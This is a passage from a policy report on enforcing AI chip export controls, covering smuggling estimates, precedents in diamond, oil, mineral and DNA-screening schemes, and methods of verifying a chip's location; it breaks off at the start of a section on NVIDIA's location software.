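The first approach starts from indictments and news reports, which allege diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some claims may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

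The second approach multiplies the number of vendors in China by how many chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips for themselves without a vendor. This gives a median of 700,000. The final estimate blends the two results and gives more weight to the first.

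The detection rate matters most to the first approach, and it is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on research finding that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the list of allegations, and no court has found that either diversion took place. The Megaspeed allegation comes from a gap of about 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed imported and what NVIDIA counted in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

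Other estimates are lower, but they overlap with Epoch AI's. Researchers at CNAS put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS. CNAS (2025) also had little evidence to work with. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of roughly 100,000 H100s, and they called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

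Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded US$3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded US$0.6 billion in server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so an importer there may see no reason to hide them from customs, while the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro allegations, the gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but this gap is large and in the direction smuggling would produce.

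### What China can make for itself

Exclusion is also a weaker sanction if the excluded buyer can use another supplier's chips. NVIDIA told Bloomberg that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle because of progress at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2024, while NVIDIA lawfully delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Most of the NVIDIA chips were weaker models designed to stay within the export limits.

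The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei will fall further behind NVIDIA. Even with generous assumptions about its production (800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027), Huawei's output would amount to about 5%, 4% and 2% of NVIDIA's total computing power in those years. The paper attributes this to Huawei's foundry, SMIC, being unable to buy the equipment it needs to make more advanced chips. The Council uses these forecasts to argue for keeping the export controls. The forecasts also compare Huawei's output with NVIDIA's worldwide sales, so we can infer little from them about whether Chinese buyers have enough chips.

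Prices are better evidence of whether Chinese chips can replace NVIDIA's. Chinese companies pay up to double the usual price for smuggled NVIDIA chips with no warranty, which few would do if Huawei could meet their needs. This suggests that Chinese chips are not yet an adequate replacement for large users. A military laboratory that needs only a few thousand processors might still be able to rely on domestic ones, because China could give it priority.

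### Two readings of the smuggling figures

The smuggling figures can support the view that the controls are failing. Epoch AI's median estimate amounts to about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and its upper bound to more than half. One vendor told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips. Chinese universities have also bought restricted chips through ordinary procurement. C4ADS found at least 56 such chips, worth US$1.7 million, bundled into larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. On this view, exclusion makes chips more expensive for a determined buyer but does not stop the buyer from getting them.

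The same median is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what xAI, a single American company, had at the time. If it is a third of China's total, then all of China's computing power, smuggled or not, is about 9% of the world's. The markup on smuggled chips also suggests that the controls limit supply. If they didn't, competition among smugglers would push prices down towards the lawful price plus the cost of transport and risk. Measuring how much the controls hold back would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them, which nobody can observe.

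Whether refusing to trade is a strong enough sanction depends on what the restriction is for. A sanction that lets 3% of world supply through still does much to limit how much computing power a rival country can gather for its largest AI models, but it is poor at keeping a few thousand chips from a weapons programme.

The estimates count only chips that entered China, so they leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. They also cover a period before November 2026, when sellers began to need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, and this requirement may close some of those routes. But the smugglers of 2024 and 2025 already faced heavy fines and long prison terms under US law. A scheme that could threaten them only with lost trade would probably have let more chips through.

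## Precedents in diamonds, oil, minerals and synthetic DNA

Four existing schemes rely on traders to refuse deals that would let goods, or the money from them, reach certain parties. They cover rough diamonds, Russian oil, minerals from central Africa and made-to-order DNA. None has a treaty body with inspectors. Governments play a large role in the diamond scheme and a very small one in the DNA scheme, so comparing the four gives some idea of how much traders achieve with strong legal backing and with almost none.

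### Diamonds

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly with alluvial diamonds, which people can dig out of river gravel with simple tools. The UN Security Council banned trade in uncertified diamonds from Angola in 1998 and took similar measures against Sierra Leone in 2000. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) recount in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* that the bans failed because rebels smuggled the stones into neighbouring countries whose exports needed no certificate.

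Governments, diamond companies and campaign groups then negotiated the Kimberley Process, which closed that route by requiring certificates from every participating country. Each participating government must control diamond production and trade at home, have exporters seal each parcel in a tamper-proof container, and issue a forgery-proof certificate for it. Customs officers in other participating countries turn away parcels without one. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants, so staying out is very expensive. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries and 99.8% of the world's rough diamond production, according to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN*.

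The Kimberley Process is a political commitment that takes legal effect through the laws each participant passes at home. The WTO's *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)*, a database entry on British trade controls, gives a regulation inherited from the EU as the legal basis for the UK's diamond rules. An importer who breaks them answers to British authorities. National laws make the standards binding, but they also leave enforcement to governments that may be weak or corrupt. Binzel and colleagues add that the scheme had no headquarters, staff or budget of its own and has expelled hardly any participants.

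Participants check one another through annual reports and visits, in which industry and campaign groups take part. Van Aaken describes the 2004 expulsion of the Republic of Congo, which had no active diamond mines and imported no diamonds but had suddenly begun to export them in huge numbers. A review mission found its controls inadequate, and it stayed out until 2007. Comparing trade records requires no inspector at the mine, and the same kind of check revealed the gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures for server shipments.

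Government certificates cover only rough stones, so the industry's World Diamond Council added a system of warranties for polished ones. Every seller states on the invoice that the diamonds come from legitimate sources, and the firm's own auditors are supposed to check this. A firm that breaks the rules can lose its membership of trade organisations. Campaigners called the system ineffective. Van Aaken is more positive, because each trader has to worry that the next one in line will report it. That pressure may depend on how tightly knit the diamond trade is, and a newly registered reseller of AI servers has no such ties to other traders.

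The ban on trade with outsiders also risked breaching World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally forbid members to discriminate against one another. WTO members granted a waiver in 2003 to prevent challenges on those grounds, and they have to keep renewing it. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) lists a waiver that ran from July 2018 to the end of 2024, and Global Affairs Canada also records that a request for an extension was on the agenda of the WTO's General Council that December. Governments that restrict AI chips would more likely rely on WTO law's exception for essential security interests. The exception does not prevent complaints, and China filed one against the US chip controls in December 2022. Companies that refuse customers on their own initiative need no waiver, since WTO rules bind only governments.

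### Did the diamond scheme reduce fighting?

Binzel and colleagues divided Africa into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across. In 689 of them, the geology and rivers made alluvial diamonds likely. They used geology instead of known mine locations because fighting affects where people dig. They then compared battles in these squares with battles in the rest from 1997 to 2013. Before the scheme, 8.7% of the diamond squares saw at least one battle in an average year. Between 2002 and 2005 the figure fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to other squares, and in later years the difference was around 7 points. Squares suited to alluvial gold, which the scheme does not cover, showed no such change.

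The scheme's measured effect may partly reflect the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in 2002, just as countries began to apply it. Angola's war ended soon after the army killed the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi, whose death was not a result of diamond certification. When Binzel and colleagues left out both countries, the early effect shrank by about half and was only weakly significant. The effects for later periods, of 4.0 and 4.5 points, were statistically stronger.

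The comparison could also mislead if fighters moved from diamond areas to other places, because the difference between the two would grow without any fall in total fighting. Such movement probably explains little of the early result, since the rate of fighting dropped in the diamond squares but stayed flat elsewhere. It is harder to rule out after the mid-2000s, when fighting elsewhere increased, though Binzel and colleagues suggest that causes unrelated to diamonds were responsible for that increase.

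Even with these doubts, this is good evidence that shutting people out of a market can work without a treaty. It is much weaker evidence for leaving enforcement to traders, because governments issued the certificates and customs officers refused the stones. No one has measured what the industry's warranties added.

### Marange and the limits of consensus

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance wars against governments. In 2008 the Zimbabwean army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners. The definition did not cover the stones because the army belonged to the government. In 2011 the Kimberley Process authorised exports by two companies working at Marange.

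Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds and was an official observer of the Kimberley Process, left in protest. It also complained that the scheme had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and had tolerated years of blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela. Its most serious charge was that the scheme had become "an accomplice to diamond laundering", in which traders mix dirty stones with clean ones. A certificate can make this easier, because buyers stop asking where a certified parcel came from.

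Participants have tried for years to widen the definition of conflict diamonds, but any change needs everyone's consent. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, a report on a speech by the World Diamond Council's president, describes failed attempts in 2019 and 2025. Western governments wanted to include violence by state forces, while many African producers saw this as a threat to their sovereignty. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, says diamond money must never fund conflicts of any kind. In 2024, Russia used the consensus rule to block discussion of its war in Ukraine, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024). The 2025 meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026, according to *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) in the jewellery trade magazine JCK. India eventually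 took the role and opened the next meeting in New Delhi on 30 November 2026, with the definition still unchanged.

In November 2024 the Kimberley Process ended its 11-year embargo on the Central African Republic and listed the country's readmission among its "major outcomes". According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*, this meant the scheme no longer classed any diamonds as conflict diamonds, although rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas. A low count of violations is therefore poor evidence of compliance if members can veto what counts as a violation. A body of exporting and importing countries that set the standard for AI chips by consensus could have the same problem.

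The United Arab Emirates has issued its first live digital certificate for a diamond shipment, with a code that lets the receiving authority confirm who issued it and when. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تُطلق أول شهادة ذكية للماس الخام* (2026) reports that the paper version remains compulsory and that a cross-border pilot will follow in 2027. Digital certificates should be harder to forge, but a customs officer still can't tell from a genuine one whether the official who issued it knew where the diamonds came from.

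### The Russian oil price cap

The price cap on Russian oil relies on declarations. From 5 December 2022, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia allowed their companies to ship, insure, finance or broker Russian crude for buyers elsewhere only if it sold for US$60 a barrel or less. They wanted to keep Russian oil on the world market while reducing Russia's earnings from it. They had reason to think this would work because thirteen insurance clubs, mostly based in the same countries, provided liability cover for about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

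Most companies that serve a tanker never see what the buyer paid for its cargo, so the US Treasury sorted companies into three tiers by their access to the price. Oil traders and brokers know the price and must keep invoices or similar records. A bank that finances a cargo can sometimes ask for the price. If it can't get the price, it must obtain a signed statement from its customer that the oil was sold at or below the cap. An insurer usually knows little beyond the ship and its owner, so it depends on such statements. A company that collects the right documents in good faith is not liable if they turn out to be false.

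This spared insurers from investigating every cargo, but it left nobody in the middle of the chain with much reason to check whether the documents were accurate. Traders could understate the oil's price and recover the difference through inflated shipping charges. In December 2023 the countries behind the cap responded by requiring a new statement for every loading and an itemised list of other costs on request. Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, had already used Russian customs records to show that crude from Pacific ports was selling well above the cap soon after the cap took effect.

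Russia responded mainly by shipping its oil without the companies that applied the cap. Buyers with obscure ownership acquired several hundred tankers, many of them old, registered them under flags with lax oversight and insured them outside the G7. The Kyiv School of Economics estimates that by 2024 this "shadow fleet" was carrying most of Russia's seaborne crude. The insurers' 90% share had overstated their control of the market, because it dated from before shipowners had a strong reason to go elsewhere.

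It is hard to say how much the cap itself cost Russia. The discount on its main export grade widened to more than US$30 a barrel in early 2023 and then narrowed considerably during the year. But the EU's ban on seaborne Russian crude began on the same day as the cap and forced Russia to find new customers, mainly in India and China, who could bargain for a lower price whether or not they cared about the cap.

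The EU and the UK lowered the price cap to US$47.60 in September 2025 without the United States. The EU also adopted a formula that regularly resets the cap to 15% below the average market price, which brought it to US$44.10 in February 2026. Enforcement has moved towards blacklisting ships. The United States imposed its first penalties in October 2023, on the owners of two tankers, and in January 2025 it blacklisted more than 180 vessels in a single day. By the end of 2025, the EU had barred nearly 600 vessels from its ports and from receiving services from EU companies.

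Ships can be blacklisted because each one has an identification number that stays with the hull for life, even if the owner changes the ship's name and flag. A chip's serial number could serve a similar purpose, but chips are harder to track, because satellites and radio signals can help to locate a tanker but not a server in a warehouse. The price declarations also resemble the end-user statements in the chip trade. In both cases, the company that signs may be the only one that knows the truth, and the companies that rely on its signature lose money if they doubt it.

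### Conflict minerals

Tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from eastern Congo have helped to finance armed groups there. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, requires companies listed in the United States to disclose what they did to find out whether their minerals funded armed groups. It does not ban the minerals, so it relies mainly on the threat of embarrassment. An EU law in effect since January 2021 requires importers to carry out checks, whether or not they are listed, and covers conflict areas beyond central Africa.

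Private auditors do much of the checking at smelters. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, runs a programme in which auditors examine a smelter's records of where it bought its ore. Electronics companies ask their suppliers to use only smelters that have passed. Smelters are a sensible place to check because only a few hundred of them connect a great many mines to a great many factories. After a smelter melts ore from several mines together, no one can separate the metal by origin. The audit still depends on paperwork completed at the mine.

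The law behind this has weakened. In 2014 a US court ruled that the government could not force companies to state that their products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". In 2017 staff at the US securities regulator said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the most demanding part of the investigation. Companies kept filing reports and private audits continued, which is modest evidence that a certification programme can outlast strict enforcement once large buyers have written it into their contracts.

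Many traders stopped buying from the region altogether, because that was the simplest way for a listed company to avoid an embarrassing disclosure. *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?* (Chang and Christensen, 2024) describes a widespread boycott that, together with a temporary Congolese ban on small-scale mining, forced miners to sell to smugglers at lower prices. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) estimates that infant deaths in villages near the affected mines more than doubled, possibly because of the lost income. Chip suppliers who risked punishment for every resale could likewise stop selling to whole countries.

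Congo and its neighbours agreed in 2011 on a system for certifying individual mines, in order to reopen the legal trade. Officials choose which mines to inspect, and auditors pass a mine if they find no evidence that it finances an armed group. A certified mine can export legally and gets a better price than smugglers pay. Only about 2% of known mines received a first audit each year, but inspectors return annually to any mine they have visited.

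Chang and Christensen tested how certification affected violence around gold mines. They compared the area within ten kilometres of a certified mine with the surroundings of uncertified mines in the same territory. In the three years after the first inspection, the probability of conflict near certified mines fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31%. But it rose by 1.9 points at a distance of 25 to 50 kilometres and by 5.1 points at 50 to 75 kilometres. Across the whole area within 75 kilometres, the probability of conflict stayed almost the same.

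Their explanation is that armed groups adapted to what auditors can see. Auditors look for gunmen at the site, read old records and interview local people. They are more likely to notice looting than a group that quietly taxes miners in return for protection. A group that knows the inspectors will return next year therefore has a reason to keep the certified mine peaceful and continue taxing it. Because the group has a limited number of fighters, this leaves other mines less protected. A survey that Chang and Christensen cite found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones, a difference that would suggest certification had succeeded if its effects further away were not measured.

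The officials may have chosen mines where violence was about to fall anyway, but Chang and Christensen found that past violence influenced which provinces the officials picked, not which mines within a province. Officials are also unlikely to have predicted both the fall in violence near each mine and the rise further out. The study covers certification of gold mines, so it provides little direct evidence about smelter audits. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2024 that the law's disclosure rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo.

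Diamond certification seems to have done better than mine certification in Congo, and coverage may explain why. Kimberley participants included all the major African exporters from the start, which left rebels few places to sell. The Congolese schemes covered scattered mines surrounded by uncertified ones. A scheme that certified only the largest data centres in Malaysia could produce the Congolese result, with clean records at those sites and more smuggling through small ones nearby. Its designers would have to measure chips arriving in China as well as violations at certified sites.

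### Synthetic DNA

Synthetic DNA comes closest to a scheme that private companies run alone. Laboratories send a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes the DNA and posts it to them. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way without access to a sample. In 2009 several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare every order with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, they ask for an explanation or refuse it. The consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes.

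These suppliers are both assessor and enforcer. Customers have no certificate that they can take from one supplier to another, and no independent auditor routinely checks whether members screen as they promise. Screening also takes expert time and delays orders, burdens that members' competitors can avoid. A customer whom a member turns away can try a supplier outside the consortium, which in most countries has no legal duty to screen.

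Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested how well suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers. They disguised the orders with simple tricks, such as splitting the virus's genes into pieces, and 36 suppliers shipped the fragments. US law did not require suppliers to screen orders, so the test measured voluntary screening. The same suppliers might well have caught a customer who did not disguise the orders.

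Better software can detect some disguises. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins would probably still work. Several screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The updated programs caught about 97% of those most likely to be dangerous. But suppliers have to install such software and act on its warnings, and nobody could require them to do so under a voluntary scheme.

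Governments have therefore been moving slowly towards compulsory screening. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, using the government's power as a customer without regulating suppliers directly. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, before the requirement had taken full effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty across the EU, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to do the same in the United States. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws, because their competitors would then have to pay for screening too.

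### What carries over to chips

| Scheme | Certifier | Enforcer | State role | Measured effect | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Governments of exporting countries | Customs officers, with trade bodies for warranties | National laws ban uncertified stones and trade with outsiders | Battles in diamond areas fell by more than half, with some doubt about the cause | Laundering of smuggled stones; violence by state forces |
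| Russian oil price cap | None; traders declare the price | Insurers, shippers and banks | Sanctions law and blacklists | Large early discount that later narrowed; hard to separate from the EU import ban | Tankers that use no G7 services |
| Conflict minerals | Auditors of mines and smelters | Manufacturers and their suppliers | Disclosure law in the US, duties on importers in the EU | Conflict near certified gold mines fell by 31%, with no net fall within 75 km | Uncertified mines and smuggling |
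| Synthetic DNA | None; suppliers screen orders themselves | The same suppliers | Mostly guidance, with laws proposed | 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised test orders | Disguised orders; suppliers that do not screen |

In some ways AI chips would be easier to certify than any of these goods. One company designs most of them and one foundry makes most of those, so a complete record of every chip could exist from the day it leaves the factory. The diamond trade also has a bottleneck, since India cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). But stones reach Indian cutters late in the chain, after anyone who wanted to hide their origin has had the chance to do so.

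Chips also have serial numbers, and each chip remains a separate object throughout its life, so an inspector who finds one in Shenzhen could in principle trace it to its first buyer. Diamonds, minerals and oil are harder to trace because a parcel of rough diamonds can contain stones from several mines, ore loses its origin in the smelter, and traders blend oil at sea. But as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case illustrate, a serial number on a sticker doesn't prove that the working chip is there, so the scheme would need some way to tie the number to the chip itself.

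AI servers are valuable enough to easily bear the cost of an audit, unlike a digger's handful of small diamonds. In one order from the Lui indictment, the servers were priced at roughly US$280,000 each. That price also makes smuggling worthwhile, although servers are heavier and harder to hide than diamonds.

Excluded buyers would find it harder to copy Russia's response. Russia could get round the insurers because anyone with money can buy an old tanker, and the oil is the same whoever insures the ship. China can't buy an equivalent of TSMC. But the trade in finished chips resembles the tanker market, because new resellers, freight companies and data centres can set up outside the certified trade in months, as long as somebody inside it supplies them with chips.

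The diamond, oil and mineral schemes try to exclude sellers, who have to bring their goods to a customs post or a willing buyer. Chip restrictions, like DNA screening, try to exclude buyers, who can send somebody else to place the order. The DNA test is therefore a worrying precedent, because nearly all the suppliers shipped even though they were dealing directly with the buyer who had something to hide.

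Certificates for chips would also have to stay accurate for longer. A Kimberley certificate needs to be accurate only when the diamonds cross a border, and an oil price declaration only when the tanker loads. An AI chip works for years after its sale and can change owners or users at any time, so assessors would have to return, as they do to Congolese mines, without giving the owner time to hide misuse.

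Remote access to chips has the least precedent in these other trades. Refusing to trade diamonds or DNA also prevents their use, since a rebel group earns nothing from a diamond that nobody will buy and a laboratory can't work with DNA that the supplier never sent. But a company in China can rent time on a chip in Malaysia that has valid papers and a genuine serial number and has never left its rack. The closest parallel is the benchtop DNA synthesiser, which lets a laboratory print its own sequences. Checking who buys the machine is not enough, because the danger depends on who uses it and what they print. Traders would similarly have to certify where the chips are and, separately, everyone who logs in.

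## Checking where a chip is

A chip's location is easier to check than who is using it or for what, because a chip can be in only one place at a time. If assessors can't tell compliance from violation for location, they are unlikely to be able to do so for users or uses.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten verification methods, six of which check location. They consider three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations with links to a state, companies that buy through shells, and brokers who exist to supply forbidden customers. A method is rated "high" if all three would find it hard to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" if one with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, not test results.

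| Method | What the checker observes | Who could do it | Extra access needed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Contracts, shipping papers and intake records for a sample of chips | Auditor, exporter or BIS | None | Low |
| On-site inspection | Servers and serial numbers | Auditor or BIS | Entry to the building | High |
| Fixed cameras | Live video of the server rooms | Auditor or BIS | Some, mainly for installation | Medium |
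| Directed video walkthrough | Live video that staff film on the auditor's instructions | Auditor or BIS | Some, remotely | Medium |
| Short-notice return | The chip itself | Auditor or BIS | Some, to remove the chip | High |
| Signal delay | How quickly the chip answers a message | Chip maker runs the system; exporter or owner starts the check | None | High |

### Following the paperwork

An auditor who traces documents picks a random sample of chips and follows each one from the manufacturer through contracts, bills of lading and transport logs to the data centre's intake records. Certifiers of sustainable commodities already work this way. If a shipment went to an undisclosed warehouse, or the quantities don't match, the auditor has grounds to ask for an explanation.

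Smugglers can forge documents, and tracing a chip tends to stop at the first foreign reseller that won't share its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think tracing would mainly confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

Records filed by someone else are harder for a smuggler to alter. Exporters must send the US government shipment details before goods leave the country, and both BIS and the customs service can read these filings. The government keeps them confidential, so a private auditor could use them only if BIS agreed to share them. They also cover only goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia does not appear in them.

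### Going to look

An inspector on site reads the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compares them with a list of what should be there. The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the listed chips has gone and the inspector picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With half the chips missing, four picks give a 94% chance. With a tenth missing, the inspector needs 22 picks for a 90% chance.

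This arithmetic works only if the list is complete, and even BIS often has no such list. Its licence and shipping records show what a company has received, which may differ from what it still has, and its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep an inventory. Data centres with validated end-user status are an exception, as they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Without a good list, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner is supposed to have, which would catch a crude fraud but not the loss of one server in ten.

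### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro case tests the idea that a site visit will reveal where chips really are. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer". According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about US$2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the conspirators had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* adds that at least US$510 million worth was allegedly sent between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

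The company then had to account for servers it no longer had. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse and used a hair dryer to move the stickers onto them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and says that Sun allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, relaying the Taipei Times, says that the conspirators also tried to get past Super Micro's own auditors.

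On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not establish what Liaw and Chang did. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that an independent review had found its current senior management unaware of the alleged scheme.

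Avellar and Grunewald know about the dummies and still rate on-site inspection "high". They presumably have a more thorough inspection in mind, since they advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who shows them round, look for signs that a sticker has been moved, and make sure that the equipment works. The best check is to switch on a server and request chip attestation, a cryptographic proof of identity made with a key stored in the chip. Unlike a sticker, which someone can move with a hair dryer, the key stays in the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for this purpose does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence.

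The alleged choice of a warehouse made such a test harder, because nobody expects stored servers to be running and a warehouse may not have the power or cooling to run more than a few. But if every server is a dummy, trying to switch on any one of them would expose the deception.

A harder problem is that inspections can come too late. If the dates in the indictment are right, half a billion dollars' worth of servers had been gone for more than six months when the inspector arrived, so even a perfect inspection would only have uncovered the loss. Discovering it would still have some value for a certification scheme, because the buyer would lose its next order, but the chips would stay in China.

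### Cameras and video calls

Video costs less than sending someone, and fixed cameras cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts its cameras in housings that reveal any tampering. In Iraq, UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department says surveillance cameras recorded the men preparing the dummies.

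However, a data centre could in principle replace a camera's live feed with a synthetic one, because software can now generate convincing video in real time. As safeguards, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor should control the encrypted connection, each camera should be in view of another, and each should hold a key that identifies it. They could not confirm that the commercial camera they considered most suitable records its location or the time, and the nuclear agency's own models are not for sale.

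In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, turn left instead of right, or open a particular rack. This makes a prerecorded video useless and a synthetic one harder to produce. It does little to expose a well-made dummy, because the auditor sees only what the camera shows, so the walkthrough would need to end with a chip signing a challenge from the auditor, as an inspection would.

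### Asking for a chip back

An assessor can have some of the chips sent in instead of travelling to them. Under one proposal, BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check that each chip is genuine and send it back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation.

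The deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country before sending it in. Meeting the deadline doesn't prove the chip was already in the right country, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours, so the proposal also suggests requiring an established courier whose records show where it collected the parcel. Staff would have to check for replicas and swapped serial numbers, but testing one chip on a bench is much easier than testing thousands in a warehouse.

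Avellar and Grunewald expect random returns to cause owners little disruption. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults, and say that returns would add only a small fraction to this. That seems optimistic for a single site. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. To have a 90% chance of discovering that a tenth of its chips were missing, an assessor would have to call in 22, more than twice that number. Four would be enough to detect the loss of half. Returns therefore suit an assessor who is looking for large-scale diversion, or who spreads requests over many sites and relies on owners not knowing who will be next.

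### Timing a signal

The delay method combines attestation with timing. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that

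distance ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t km

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 8 milliseconds. At the speed of ordinary fibre, the chip is at most 800 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. Some links are faster, but even light in a vacuum would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

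The delay gives only a rough location. An 800 km radius around Singapore takes in peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra and a little of southern Thailand. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, could produce the same delay, because cables take detours and network equipment slows the signal. More landmarks would narrow the area, but probably not to one building, so a certifier could not tell from the delay whether a chip had moved across town to an uncertified data centre. The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a landmark in the city within little more than a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

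Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away. This helps the assessor if the owner has to prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because a slow reply proves nothing and the owner has to explain it. If the rule says only that the chip must not be in China, the owner benefits from the delay, since a slow reply could come from a chip inside or outside China. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that opponents could manipulate the network connection or gain control of a landmark. Placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip to a specific site would make both harder to do undetected.

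The system would be cheap. Developing the chips' firmware would cost less than US$1 million, and the landmarks would cost US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year. US$12.5 million would buy about 45 AI servers at the price in the Lui indictment.

A chip has to be installed, switched on and connected before it can respond to a location check, so the method doesn't work during shipping and storage. Much smuggling happens at that stage, when a reseller's servers disappear on the way to a data centre that may never have expected them. A certifier could partly address this by counting a chip as missing if it had not responded within, say, 60 days of delivery. Such a rule would have made it harder to explain why thousands of servers were sitting in a warehouse.

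### NVIDIA's location software

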